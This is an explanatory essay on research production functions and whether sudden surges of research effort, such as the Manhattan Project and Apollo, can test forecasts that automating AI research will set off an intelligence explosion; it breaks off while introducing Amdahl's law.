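# What the Manhattan Project, Apollo and other crash research programs say about the returns to sudden jumps in research effort

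## What question could a crash research program answer?

Economists often describe technological progress with a formula that links how much research a society does to how fast its technology improves. They fitted it to decades of records in which research effort grew by a few percent a year. AI forecasters now apply the same formula to a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and research effort rises a hundredfold or more within a few years. Nobody knows whether the formula holds there, because the records contain no comparable jump.

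A few historical programs come closer. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War, and the Apollo program landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Both multiplied the effort on one goal within a few years. If the formula describes sudden jumps as well as slow growth, it should fit programs like these.

Researchers at METR (2026), an organization that assesses risks from advanced AI, study the economics of AI-driven research to learn whether the rapid progress of the past five years will accelerate. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from the AI company Anthropic on how much of its research and development work AI systems carried out with only broad human supervision. The share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

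### The research production function

Economists call the formula a research production function. A common version reads:

(dA/dt)/A = αS^λA^(−β)

The left side is the proportional growth rate of A, the technology level, so it equals 0.02 if A improves by 2% a year. A is an index of how good a technology is, such as output per unit of input in an economy or the efficiency of an algorithm. S is research effort, the amount of research work per year, which economists measure by the number of researchers or by spending adjusted for researchers' wages. The constant α only sets the scale. Most of the argument is about the two exponents.

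λ (lambda) measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to more effort at the same moment. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. Below 1 the gain is smaller, because people who work on the same problems at the same time partly duplicate each other, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, assume λ = 0.75. On that value, a hundredfold rise in effort speeds research up only about thirtyfold.

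β (beta) measures how quickly further progress gets harder as the technology level rises. The usual explanation is that researchers find the easy ideas first, and the economists' name for it is "fishing out". With β = 1 and a constant number of researchers, the growth rate halves each time the technology level doubles. Crowding sets in the moment new people arrive and would disappear if they left. Depletion builds up only as the technology advances, and sending people home does not reverse it.

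Suppose effort grows at a steady rate for a long time. Technology's growth rate can stay constant only if S^λ rises as fast as A^β, so technology must grow at λ/β times the rate of effort. This ratio is r, the returns to research. It is the number of times technology doubles for each lasting doubling of research effort. At r = 0.3, a society has to double its research effort more than three times to double its technology once.

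### Why r = 1 is a threshold

As long as humans do the research, S depends on population, schooling and budgets, which are outside the formula. Once AI systems do the work, S depends on A. If better software halves the computing power needed to run one artificial researcher, a company can run two on the same machines. Chan and colleagues take the simplest case, in which research effort S is proportional to the technology level A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that r exceeds 1, every improvement raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates without any more people or computers. Progress slows if r is below 1 and continues at a constant rate if r is exactly 1.

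Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so that the same hardware can run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second doubling needs six papers and lasts three months, the third needs eighteen and lasts four and a half, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes one and a half times as many papers, the second lasts a month and a half, each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the infinite series of doublings would finish eight months after it began. With no crowding (λ = 1), r is about 0.63 in the first case and about 1.71 in the second. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the workforce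 grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

The infinite series is an artifact. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how far off those limits are. They also have doubts about the step from A to S. That step is straightforward if A measures how efficiently a given AI system runs. But most estimates of r measure how efficiently developers can train a system to a given level, and Chan and colleagues call it "potentially questionable" to treat a gain in training efficiency as a proportional gain in researchers.

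### What slow growth has shown

The standard estimates for the whole US economy come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020; the 2017 working paper explains the method in detail). They divided national spending on intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, films and books, by the average earnings of college-educated men. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, which rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year. Productivity growth stayed roughly flat over the period and then weakened, so growth per unit of research effort fell by a factor of 41.

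For the years 1930 to 2015, the published estimate of β is about 3.1 if λ is 1, and about 2.4 if λ is 0.75. (The working paper had put the first figure at 3.4.) The ratio r of λ to β is nearly the same in both cases, since 1 divided by 3.1 is 0.32 and 0.75 divided by 2.4 is 0.31. The ratios are close because, when effort and technology both grow steadily, the data determine r but give almost no information about λ or β separately. Bloom and his co-authors assumed λ = 0.75 as a check on their main results, rather than estimating it from their series. MacAskill and Moorhouse adopted the assumption, noting that λ is hard to separate from the effect of depletion.

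An article in the magazine Asterisk argues that ideas may be getting harder to sell rather than running out. If so, the economy-wide β partly reflects trouble in bringing inventions to market, and the difficulty of research has risen less than β implies.

The estimates also differ widely between fields. Bloom and colleagues found a β of only 0.2 for computer chips, where research effort rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014 while the number of transistors on a chip grew steadily by about 35% a year. If λ = 1, that gives an r of 5. For corn yields, one version of their calculation gave a β of 7.2, and so an r of 0.14. Some of the difference comes from how each technology is measured. Using an index that grows twice as fast in percentage terms halves β and doubles r, even though the research is the same. An r for one field is therefore a poor guide to another, and even within a field r means little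 unless one knows what A measures.

For AI software, the estimates that forecasters cite most come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 used publication records to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central values of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, above the threshold for explosive growth. According to the research group Epoch AI, the conventional inference is that returns are strong enough for the loop to explode if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs behind it.

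These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval lies wholly above 1 only for language models, where it runs from 1.07 to 3.21, and one of the others runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Publication records are also a rough proxy for research effort. Language models use ideas from computer vision, so counting publications in one field misses some of the effort behind its progress, and the estimate is wrong if the missing effort grew at a different rate from the counted effort. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates are biased upward. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and some of the progress that the estimates credit to research may have depended on it, so r would be lower with computing held fixed. Estimates based on AI companies' staff and computing budgets have other problems.

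### How far the forecasts reach

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what it would take to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. In their baseline, the economy of the past century, research effort grows 4% a year and, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, technology improves by 1.25% a year. To make progress ten times faster immediately, effort must jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To sustain that pace as ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade, for a total increase of about 600-fold.

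They expect research effort to grow far more than that. Their conservative scenario begins when the combined research ability of AI systems matches that of humans. It assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that AI software sets off no feedback loop of the kind described above. Efficiency gains and a growing supply of computers for running AI still expand the research effort fivefold every year, or roughly ten million times in a decade. According to the formula, this raises the technology level about fiftyfold, which is more than three hundred years of progress at the old rate. Because laboratories, physical experiments and drug trials will not multiply along with the artificial researchers, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold, which is still only a thousandth of the increase they project.

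This forecast uses an r of about 0.3 for the economy as a whole, well below 1, and its speed comes entirely from the size of the input. Chan and colleagues study AI software, where the feedback loop drives the acceleration, but they also start from a jump in research effort. They divide the amount of text a single large developer can generate in a day by the amount an AI system produces in doing one researcher's daily work. The result is equivalent to about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. From there, using the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates across the three fields (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), they calculate that progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it down.

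The historical record covers fewer doublings of research effort than the forecast does. US research effort rose 23-fold, or about four and a half doublings, over some seventy years. The forecast is for a rise of either 600-fold (a little over nine doublings) or ten-million-fold (about 23 doublings) in ten years.

### The out-of-range objection

Ho and Whitfill cite this gap as a reason to doubt their own numbers. Economists wrote the formula for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and productivity both grow by a few percent a year. Inputs that grow by orders of magnitude in a few years are well beyond anything observed, and Ho and Whitfill would not be surprised if the formula were badly wrong there. Chan and colleagues, who on balance think an intelligence explosion is possible, have the same reservation. They note that economists have checked these models against growth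 of a few percent a year, while an explosion could produce double-digit rates or higher. They add that the formula breaks down at the extreme. It implies that infinite labor would yield infinite progress in finite time, but some problems can only be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

The formula may still hold for a thousandfold increase in effort even though, like every formula, it fails at infinity, but slow growth can't show whether it does. A note in MacAskill and Moorhouse, who credit the point to the economist Philip Trammell, shows how much the answer matters. In the note, the pace of progress rises with the logarithm of effort rather than with a power of effort, S^0.75. This might happen if the work that many people can do in parallel gradually ran out. If the units are chosen so that both versions respond identically to a small increase today, a year of 4% growth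 in effort raises the pace by about 3% in either version. Over longer periods, a different value of β can make up for much of the difference between them.

With ten million times the effort, and leaving depletion aside, the power version makes progress nearly 180,000 times faster. The logarithmic version makes it about 13 times faster, with productivity growing by 19.6% a year instead of 1.5%. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on the logarithmic version a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear", especially once ideas also get harder to find. They still judge it more likely than not, mainly because they expect AI research effort to grow by so much more than required. But that margin results from the power law. Under the logarithm, a further tenfold increase in effort adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate, so effort beyond the requirement speeds up progress much less.

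### Why look at sudden surges

The effect of λ is easier to separate from depletion when research effort jumps suddenly than when it grows slowly. In the first months after a jump, the technology level has hardly changed, so depletion has not yet affected progress, and any change in the pace of progress reflects λ almost entirely. The values of λ in use differ widely. A hundredfold increase in effort makes progress about 30 times faster at λ = 0.75, 100 times faster at λ = 1, and more than 600 times faster at λ = 1.40, the average Chan and colleagues calculate from the AI estimates. A value of 1.40 would mean that additional researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way, which may be true of a young field that is growing gradually but is a bold assumption about a sudden influx.

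Bloom and colleagues suggested in 2017 that λ might differ between the short run and the long run. If a country tried to double its research within a single year, they wrote, duplication and a shortage of talented people could certainly hold it back, whereas a gradual increase might largely avoid both problems. So even a perfect estimate of λ from gradual growth could be wrong for a jump. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu that attributes about half of the apparent crowding effect to a decline in the average ability of researchers as their numbers grow. Artificial researchers might avoid this part of the problem, since a company can copy its best system instead of hiring ever weaker candidates. Human programs could not do this, so in that respect they may understate what AI could do.

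A crash program, for this purpose, is one that multiplies the research effort on one goal or field several times over within a few years. The speed of the increase matters as much as its size. Chip research expanded 18-fold, but it took more than four decades at under 7% a year, so it belongs with the slow-growth evidence. The formula uses the input factor, k, which is how many times larger research effort became than it had been before the surge. A very expensive program can have a small k if its field was already large or if most of the money went into buildings and machines. Chan and colleagues observe that the leading AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined, but that comparison measures national commitment rather than k.

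The speed-up from a crash program is harder to measure than the effort. The speed-up is how many times faster progress went than it would have gone without the surge, so calculating it requires a date by which somebody would have reached the same result without the program. For a bomb or a Moon landing, that date is a matter of historical judgment, and moving it by a few years can change the estimated speed-up a great deal.

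No program has ever multiplied research effort by ten million, so past programs cannot show whether the formula holds at the scale where forecasters want to use it. They could still provide evidence against it. If λ were far below 0.75 when effort rose only ten- or twentyfold, there would be little reason to trust the power law for a ten-millionfold increase.

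## What does the standard model predict when research effort jumps?

Suppose the research effort in a field has been constant for years, then becomes k times as large overnight and stays there. The research production function gives an exact prediction of what follows. Multiplying both sides by βA^β turns it into:

d(A^β)/dt = αβS^λ

The technology level no longer appears on the right side of the equation, so A^β rises each year by an amount that depends only on that year's effort. Under constant effort, it rises in a straight line. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses this solution as the basis for its methods of fitting the formula to data.

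Choose units so that A equals 1 on the day of the jump, and let g be the growth rate just before it. After t years:

without the jump, A^β = 1 + βgt

with the jump, A^β = 1 + βgk^λt

growth rate after the jump = gk^λ / (1 + βgk^λt)

On the first day t is zero, so progress is k^λ times as fast as before. The growth rate then falls, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. After a long time, technology grows at nearly the same rate with the jump as without it, but stays at a higher level. The ratio between the two values of A^β approaches k^λ, so the ratio between the technology levels approaches k^(λ/β), which is k^r. The eventual gain from a given jump therefore depends only on r. At r = 0.3125, a permanent tenfold rise in effort eventually leaves technology about twice as advanced as it would have been.

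### Why slow growth hides λ

When effort grows at a steady rate n and technology at a steady rate g, we can infer only the ratio r = λ/β from the record, and it equals g/n. In the baseline that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, effort grows 4% a year and technology 1.25%, so r is 0.3125. The (λ, β) pairs (0.5, 1.6), (0.75, 2.4) and (1, 3.2) all fit this record perfectly, with the scale constant α adjusted to make up for any difference in level.

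Real records have irregularities that could, in principle, allow the two exponents, λ and β, to be estimated separately. Erdil and colleagues tried this with the US series assembled by Bloom and colleagues. Between 1948 and 2014, the logarithms of research effort and productivity had a correlation of 0.974. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ shrinks the useful sample for estimating λ and β separately by a factor of 1 − ρ². This reduces 67 years of data to the equivalent of about three, and the formula has three unknown constants.

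Their best fit put λ at 1.33 (standard error 0.82), which is compatible with anything from zero to nearly three, and β at 5.42 (standard error 2.51). They estimated the ratio of the two, r, much more precisely, at about 0.25 (standard error 0.06), after excluding simulated samples in which λ was negative. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives 0.27, and Bloom and colleagues had 0.32, so the methods roughly agree on r. But the fit could not rule out λ = 0 at the usual level of significance. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the series are only weak evidence that the research Bloom and colleagues counted influenced productivity at all, and that anyone who believes it did must have other reasons. The precise estimate of r also depends on assuming that λ is well above zero.

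A sudden jump in research effort breaks the correlation between effort and the technology level, because effort changes before technology does. If effort jumps by a factor of k, the growth rate is immediately multiplied by k^λ, so dividing the log of the ratio of new to old growth rates by log k gives λ.

This measurement also avoids the units problem that makes r hard to compare across fields. Using an index that grows twice as fast doubles r, but it doesn't change the ratio between the growth rates before and after the jump, so λ stays the same. A value of λ from rocketry could therefore mean the same thing as a value from software, though the two may not be equal.

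The economist Philip Trammell uses the same reasoning to propose an experiment in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Larger and larger groups of AI agents would work on the same well-defined research problem, and their progress would be compared over a fixed period. That would separate the diminishing returns to working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem. Crash programs are a much less controlled version of this experiment, because there is only one group of researchers and historians have to estimate how a comparison group would have done.

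The method requires the jump in effort to have a cause outside the research itself, such as a war or a political decision. If a discovery makes a goal look much easier and governments then spend much more on it, α rises along with S. An analyst who attributes all the extra speed to the extra effort will then overestimate λ.

### Tenfold effort for four years

The three pairs of exponents that fit slow growth equally well produce very different predictions for a surge, such as a tenfold increase in effort that starts from the 1.25% baseline and lasts four years.

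With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, the growth rate jumps by a factor of 10^0.75, or 5.62, from 1.25% to 7.0%. The product βg is 2.4 × 0.0125 = 0.03, so after four years A^β is 1 + 0.03 × 5.62 × 4 = 1.675. Taking the 2.4th root gives a technology level of 1.24. The natural logarithm of 1.24 is 0.215, and dividing by 0.0125 a year gives 17.2 years' worth of ordinary progress. The same steps for the other pairs give:

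| λ | β | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate after four years | Technology level after four years | Equivalent ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 4.0% | 3.2% | 1.15 | 11.3 years |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 7.0% | 4.2% | 1.24 | 17.2 years |
| 1 | 3.2 | 12.5% | 4.8% | 1.35 | 23.9 years |

Decades of smooth data would look the same in all three cases, but four years of tenfold effort produce twice as much progress in the last case as in the first. The difference is clearest in the first year, when the three cases yield 3.1, 5.2 and 8.4 years of ordinary progress. The growth rates differ by more than a factor of three at the start, but by only a factor of one and a half by the end of the fourth year.

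The three cases keep converging if the surge continues. With effort at ten times its baseline path indefinitely, and both growing 4% a year, all three approach the same lead of about 58 years of ordinary progress, which is how long effort growing at 4% would take to rise tenfold. Half of that lead takes about 22 years to build up at λ = 0.5, 12 years at 0.75 and 7 years at 1. A long, slow build-up of research is therefore poor evidence on λ, even if it ends at a very high level.

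Depletion also lowers estimates of λ from shorter surges. In the λ = 1 case, technology made 23.9 years' worth of ordinary progress in four years, an average speed-up of about six. Dividing the logarithm of six by the logarithm of ten gives an estimate of 0.78 instead of 1. In the middle case, the same shortcut gives 0.63 instead of 0.75. Estimates from any program that tries to push a technology as far as possible, without a fixed stopping point, need to be corrected for this.

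### After the surge

Most crash programs are temporary. If effort in the middle case drops back after four years to where 4% annual growth would have brought it, the growth rate falls from 4.2% to 0.84%. This is lower than the 1.25% rate before the program, because the program has already found the ideas that ordinary research would have found over the following years. At that point the field is about 13 years ahead of where it would have been without the program. Twenty years later, the lead has shrunk to about eight years.

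The model predicts a slump after a crash program even when the surge worked as intended, so a slump is not evidence that the program failed. The drop in the growth rate on the day the effort is withdrawn gives a second measurement of λ. The growth rate is then lower than the same effort would have produced without the program, and this gap reflects the accumulated depletion and so gives β. Researchers with good records of a field from before, during and after a surge could in principle estimate both exponents, and therefore r.

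### Programs with a fixed goal

Many crash programs aim at a single result and count as finished when they reach it. For these the mathematics is simpler. Let the goal become feasible at some technology level A*. To get there, A^β must rise by a fixed amount, and each year of research adds αβS^λ to it. The product of S^λ and the time taken is therefore the same for every constant level of effort, so that:

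time with the program = time without it / k^λ

β has dropped out, and no long-run correction for depletion is needed. The fast program and the slow one work through the same series of increasingly hard problems, so the difficulty affects both equally. Nor does anyone need to decide what A* is, which is fortunate, since nobody has an agreed index on which a working bomb or a Moon landing has a number.

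If a goal is 20 years away at constant effort, ten times the effort would reach it in 6.3 years at λ = 0.5, 3.6 years at λ = 0.75 and 2 years at λ = 1. At λ = 1.40, the value Chan and colleagues use for AI research, it would take less than ten months.

The formula also predicts the total labor a program needs. A program with k times the effort that finishes k^λ times sooner uses k^(1−λ) times as many researcher-years. At tenfold effort, that is 3.2 times as many for λ = 0.5, 1.8 times as many for λ = 0.75 and the same number for λ = 1. At λ = 1.40, the faster program would need only 40% of the researcher-years of the slow one. Applying that value to a sudden surge therefore implies that rushing reduces total labor, which few managers of large projects would expect.

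Turning the time formula around gives the implied λ, the value that would make the observed effort produce the observed speed-up:

implied λ = ln(speed-up) / ln(k)

The speed-up here is the time the goal would have taken without the program, counted from the program's start, divided by the time it actually took. If a tenfold program takes four years to reach a goal that was otherwise 20 years away, the speed-up is five and the implied λ is 0.70. If the goal was otherwise ten years away, the implied λ is 0.40, and if it was 40 years away, the implied λ is 1. Each doubling of the assumed wait adds 0.30 to λ for a tenfold program but only 0.15 for a hundredfold program, so disagreement about the counterfactual date matters least for the largest surges.

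Errors in k also change the implied λ. If effort in the four-year program rose twentyfold instead of tenfold, the implied λ drops from 0.70 to 0.54. Erdil and colleagues describe two ways to get k wrong. The first is to draw the boundaries of a new field too narrowly or too broadly. In computer chess, an analyst could count only the people who work on the leading chess engines, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count can grow far faster because it starts from almost nothing. The second mistake is to measure research effort by spending without adjusting for prices. When spending is already large, more of it can push up prices, and twice the budget then buys less than twice the work. Both an overly narrow count and unadjusted spending make k too large and the implied λ too small.

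Real programs also take time to recruit, so their peak size overstates their total effort, which the model measures as the sum of S^λ over the years. Suppose a program grows linearly from one to ten times the original effort over four years and ends when it reaches full strength. At λ = 0.75, it achieves as much as a constant effort of 5.3 times the original level over the same period. An analyst who used the peak figure of ten would calculate λ as 0.54 instead of 0.75.

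### When effort would have grown anyway

So far the comparison has been with a field whose effort stays flat. A historian who estimates that a goal was 20 years off usually assumes that the field would have kept growing during those years. If effort would have grown at a rate n over a wait of T years, the time with a program held constant at k times the initial effort becomes:

(e^(λnT) − 1) / (λnk^λ)

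If n is 4% and T is 20 years, tenfold effort reaches the goal in 7.8, 4.9 or 3.1 years for λ of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, instead of the 6.3, 3.6 or 2 years it takes when n is zero. The program takes longer because the goal requires more research. Twenty years of growing effort produce as much research as 25 to 31 years at the initial level, depending on λ.

Ignoring this growth makes λ look too low. If the goal is reached in 4.9 years, the simple formula gives an implied λ of 0.61, when the true value is 0.75. The longer formula can't be solved neatly for λ, but a simple correction comes close when growth is moderate. It compares the program with the effort the field would have had halfway through the counterfactual wait, rather than with effort at the program's start. At 4% growth, effort after ten years would have been 1.49 times its initial level, so a tenfold program counts as only 6.7-fold.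 Using 6.7 for k gives an implied λ of 0.74. The correction is larger when growth is faster. In a field already growing by 10% a year, the tenfold program would count as less than fourfold.

Even with perfect figures for k and the counterfactual date, one program is only one observation, and research progress is partly luck. Erdil and colleagues found a conspicuous jump in the efficiency of the chess engine Stockfish in 2020, when its developers introduced neural-network methods. The implied λ would be high for a crash program that coincided with a jump like that and low for one that just missed it. In a single episode, such luck is indistinguishable from the effect of effort.

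### Where λ = 0.75 comes from

Bloom and colleagues used the 0.75 that MacAskill and Moorhouse borrowed only as a side check. They preferred λ = 1 in their main calculations for several reasons. Their measure of research effort divides research spending by wages, so a less talented recruit who earns less already counts as less than one researcher, and λ does not need to include that part of the diminishing returns. Even halving the growth of research effort, which they call an extreme adjustment, would not have changed their conclusion that research productivity is falling. They also saw no consensus on the right value. The economist Michael Kremer, whom they cite, had considered a λ above 1 on the grounds that researchers benefit from each other's presence.

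MacAskill and Moorhouse regard 0.75 as a conservative value for λ. They support it by citing *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, by Charles Jones and John Williams, as some evidence that λ is greater than 0.5. That still leaves a wide range of possible speedups, since a tenfold increase in effort makes research 3.2 times as fast if λ is 0.5 and 5.6 times as fast if it is 0.75.

Other estimates go lower. An appendix to *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects earlier estimates of the exponent on research effort, ranging from 0.1 to 0.85. One paper, by Michael Porter and Scott Stern, gives values from 0.20 to 0.85, depending on the version of the model. Several studies that relate patents to research spending give values between about 0.1 and 0.35. Erdil and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of many such estimates, by Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves, which also found fairly strong diminishing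 returns to research inputs. But patents are a doubtful measure of progress, because changes in the law can change their number even when research stays the same.

The research effort needed for a given acceleration depends heavily on λ. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a tenfold speed-up requires an immediate 21.5-fold jump in effort, using λ = 0.75. The jump would be 10-fold at λ = 1 and 100-fold at λ = 0.5. Effort must then keep growing to sustain the pace for a decade, but this further growth depends only on r, so it is the same for all three values. A century of progress in a decade therefore requires about a 290-fold increase in effort at λ = 1, 620-fold at 0.75 and 2,900-fold at 0.5.

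MacAskill and Moorhouse project far more research effort than any of these totals, so their forecast can hold even if λ is well below 0.75. If research effort grows fivefold every year and r stays at 0.3125, the formula gives a century of progress in ten years for any λ above a break-even value of just under 0.3. This calculation leaves out laboratories and slow experiments, which they account for separately. Values of λ above 0.5 are well above break-even, but many of the patent studies give values near or below it.

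## Why might ten times the effort buy less than ten times the speed?

A larger research effort may achieve less per person because researchers repeat each other's work, recruits are less able or need training, or some steps have to wait for others. If effort is measured by budgets, rising pay has a similar effect. Any of these could produce the same λ for a program of one particular size, so that value alone doesn't show which is responsible. Their effects differ as effort rises further, and most of them leave other evidence, such as a jump in salaries or a timetable that more money couldn't shorten.

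### Duplicated work

A factory owner who doubles the workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods by doing everything twice. Trammell points out that the same isn't guaranteed in research. A second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing, so a second team speeds up progress only if it does something different from the first.

How much effort overlap wastes depends on how many different problems are worth working on. Suppose a field has 100 promising problems and each researcher picks one at random. Ten researchers cover 9.6 of the problems on average, a hundred cover 63, and a thousand cover practically all of them. Going from ten researchers to a hundred multiplies the useful work by 6.6, which implies a λ of 0.82. Going from a hundred to a thousand multiplies it by only 1.6, which implies a λ of 0.20. If a manager assigned the problems instead, a hundred researchers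 would cover all 100, so λ would be 1 up to that point and zero beyond it.

Competition probably makes the overlap worse. *Parallel Research, Multiple Intellectual Property Right Protection Instruments* (Bulut and Moschini, 2005) starts from the standard result in patent-race theory that competing firms choose more similar research projects than would be best for society. That result comes from models rather than a count of wasted projects, but it suggests that a crash program under one management should have less accidental duplication than a race between several companies or countries. When such a program did fund the same work twice, its managers probably did so deliberately.

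### Scarce people and higher pay

Research spending is roughly the number of researchers multiplied by their pay. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, Romer (2001) uses this relationship to argue that a government can spend much more on research and get no more of it. If the number of trained people is fixed, the extra money can only raise their wages.

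Some of a sudden increase in research funding can go to higher pay instead of more research. The best-known evidence is Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), which compares federal research spending with survey data on the pay of scientific staff. During the US defense build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending rose 11% as a share of GDP. According to Romer, Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. If all the new money had gone to physicists, it would have bought only about 4.5% more of their work. Goolsbee concludes that conventional estimates of how well research policy works may be 30 to 50% too high.

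Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) reports that Goolsbee found federal spending had large effects on the pay of aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose skills defense projects needed. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defense, saw no such gains. This difference makes it less likely that a general rise in engineers' pay explains the result.

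If pay kept responding in the same proportion, a tenfold budget would nearly quadruple physicists' pay and buy only about 2.7 times as much of their work. This is only an illustration, because it extrapolates from an 11% increase to a 900% one, but it shows how badly a budget could overstate the increase in effort. If λ is really 1, progress would become 2.7 times as fast, but an analyst who used the budget to measure effort would put k at 10 and calculate a λ of 0.42.

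Higher pay also affects employers outside the program. A computer manufacturer without a federal contract has to match the new salaries of electrical engineers, so it can afford fewer of them. Goolsbee describes this as government funding directly crowding out private invention. A crash program may therefore reach its own goal quickly while slowing research elsewhere, and an estimate of λ from the program alone leaves out that slowdown.

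New students can't relieve the shortage in time. A first degree takes four years and a doctorate, according to Romer, another four to eight, so most people drawn into a subject by high salaries would finish training after a four-year research program had ended. The supply of foreign scientists responds faster. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates US universities awarded each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 for American citizens and doubled from 4,500 to 9,000 for noncitizens.

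In peacetime, a crash program will probably raise salaries in the specialties it needs, so its budget will grow faster than its staff. A wartime government may be able to move scientists from other work without outbidding their employers. Other projects would then be abandoned, but pay would not have to rise.

### Less able recruits

If the most able people enter research first, an expanding field has to recruit people who are less good at it. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate this effect in the United States, where the number of researchers rose sixfold between 1960 and 2017. They infer ability from earnings, using a model in which people choose college and careers partly for the pay. They estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49%, so six times as many people supplied only about three times as much research ability. Measuring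 effort by the number of researchers would therefore give a λ of about 0.62 even if researchers never got in each other's way.

Patent records are consistent with this account but don't prove it. In a later appendix, Ekerdt and Wu find that inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent, though they note that differences in experience could explain part of the gap. They also cite a Danish study by Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, in which the average IQ of new doctoral students fell substantially as doctoral places expanded after 2002. That expansion is more like a crash program than six decades of gradual growth are.

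MacAskill and Moorhouse treated this fall in average ability as about half of the apparent crowding effect, but Ekerdt and Wu distinguish the two. Crowding (a λ below 1) reduces returns as the number of researchers grows, even if researchers remain the same share of a growing population. Average ability falls only while that share is rising. In the United States, it rose from 0.6% of the labor force in 1960 to 1.4% in 2017.

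The "half" refers to the long decline in research productivity, which most economists had attributed to ideas getting harder to find. Correcting for ability therefore lowers β and does not change λ. With λ set to 1, Ekerdt and Wu's data give a β of 1.8 before the correction, so r is about 0.56. The correction multiplies r by 1.85, to about 1.03. The ability of AI copies would not fall, so this is a reason to expect higher returns from them, but it is little evidence of how well they would work in parallel.

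Ekerdt and Wu also question one of the reasons Bloom and colleagues gave for preferring λ = 1, that dividing research spending by wages already allows for weaker recruits. If researchers' average ability halves and their pay halves with it, spending on a given number of them also halves, and dividing it by the new average wage still gives the same number of people. The division corrects for changes in the general level of pay, but not for the fall in ability.

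In a surge, declining ability would be hard to distinguish from crowding, because both reduce what each additional person achieves. But the 49% figure is probably far too high for a crash program. Ekerdt and Wu attribute most of the decline to the growth of college education, which brought weaker students into the pool of potential researchers, whereas a four-year program draws on people who already have degrees. Between 2013 and 2015, American researchers who stayed in research earned only about 6% more than graduates who moved into or out of it. If pay is a fair guide to ability, hiring modestly more researchers from among existing graduates would lower average ability very little.

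A program with enough money or prestige can start with better people than its field had before. Its staff should then be strongest in the early years and closer to average when the program is largest, and other fields should lose some of their best researchers.

### Newcomers and coordination

Capable recruits still need time to become useful, and someone has to teach them. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, observed in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Suppose a team of ten takes on ninety newcomers, and each newcomer needs a tenth of an experienced person's time for six months. Teaching then takes up nine tenths of the original team's time, which leaves the equivalent of one person working on the project for those six months.

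If all one hundred people are fully productive after that, a one-year program produces only about five times the original team's output. Over four years, the average rises to nearly nine times. The implied λ is therefore 0.70 for the short program and 0.94 for the long one, even though the staff and training period are the same. Training delays make a surge start slowly and then speed up, whereas depletion has the opposite effect. Researchers could distinguish the two using yearly records of progress, but not from a single completion date.

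Communication is a more lasting problem. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how human effort scales in work done with AI, summarizes Brooks's law as communication overhead that grows with the square of team size. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people, and a team of a hundred has 4,950. If everyone spends 12 minutes of a 40-hour week talking with each colleague, members of the smaller team lose 4.5% of the week and members of the larger team lose almost half, so the larger team does the work of about 50 people. Beyond that size, each new member takes up more time than they add, and in a team of 200, communication would fill almost the whole week.

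Large organizations avoid this by dividing the work so that most people need to talk to only a few others. How far they can do so depends on the problem. A program whose work divides into parts with clear boundaries should be able to absorb many more people than one in which every change affects everything else. Successful crash programs should therefore have strong central offices and many fairly independent groups, and their worst delays should come where the groups' work has to fit together.

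### Steps that have to wait

Some work can't be sped up by adding people. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. In AI, Chan and colleagues point to training runs, which can take three months or more.

Computer scientists have a formula for this, called Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of the original time goes to serial steps, and k times the effort makes the rest k times as fast, then:

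speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

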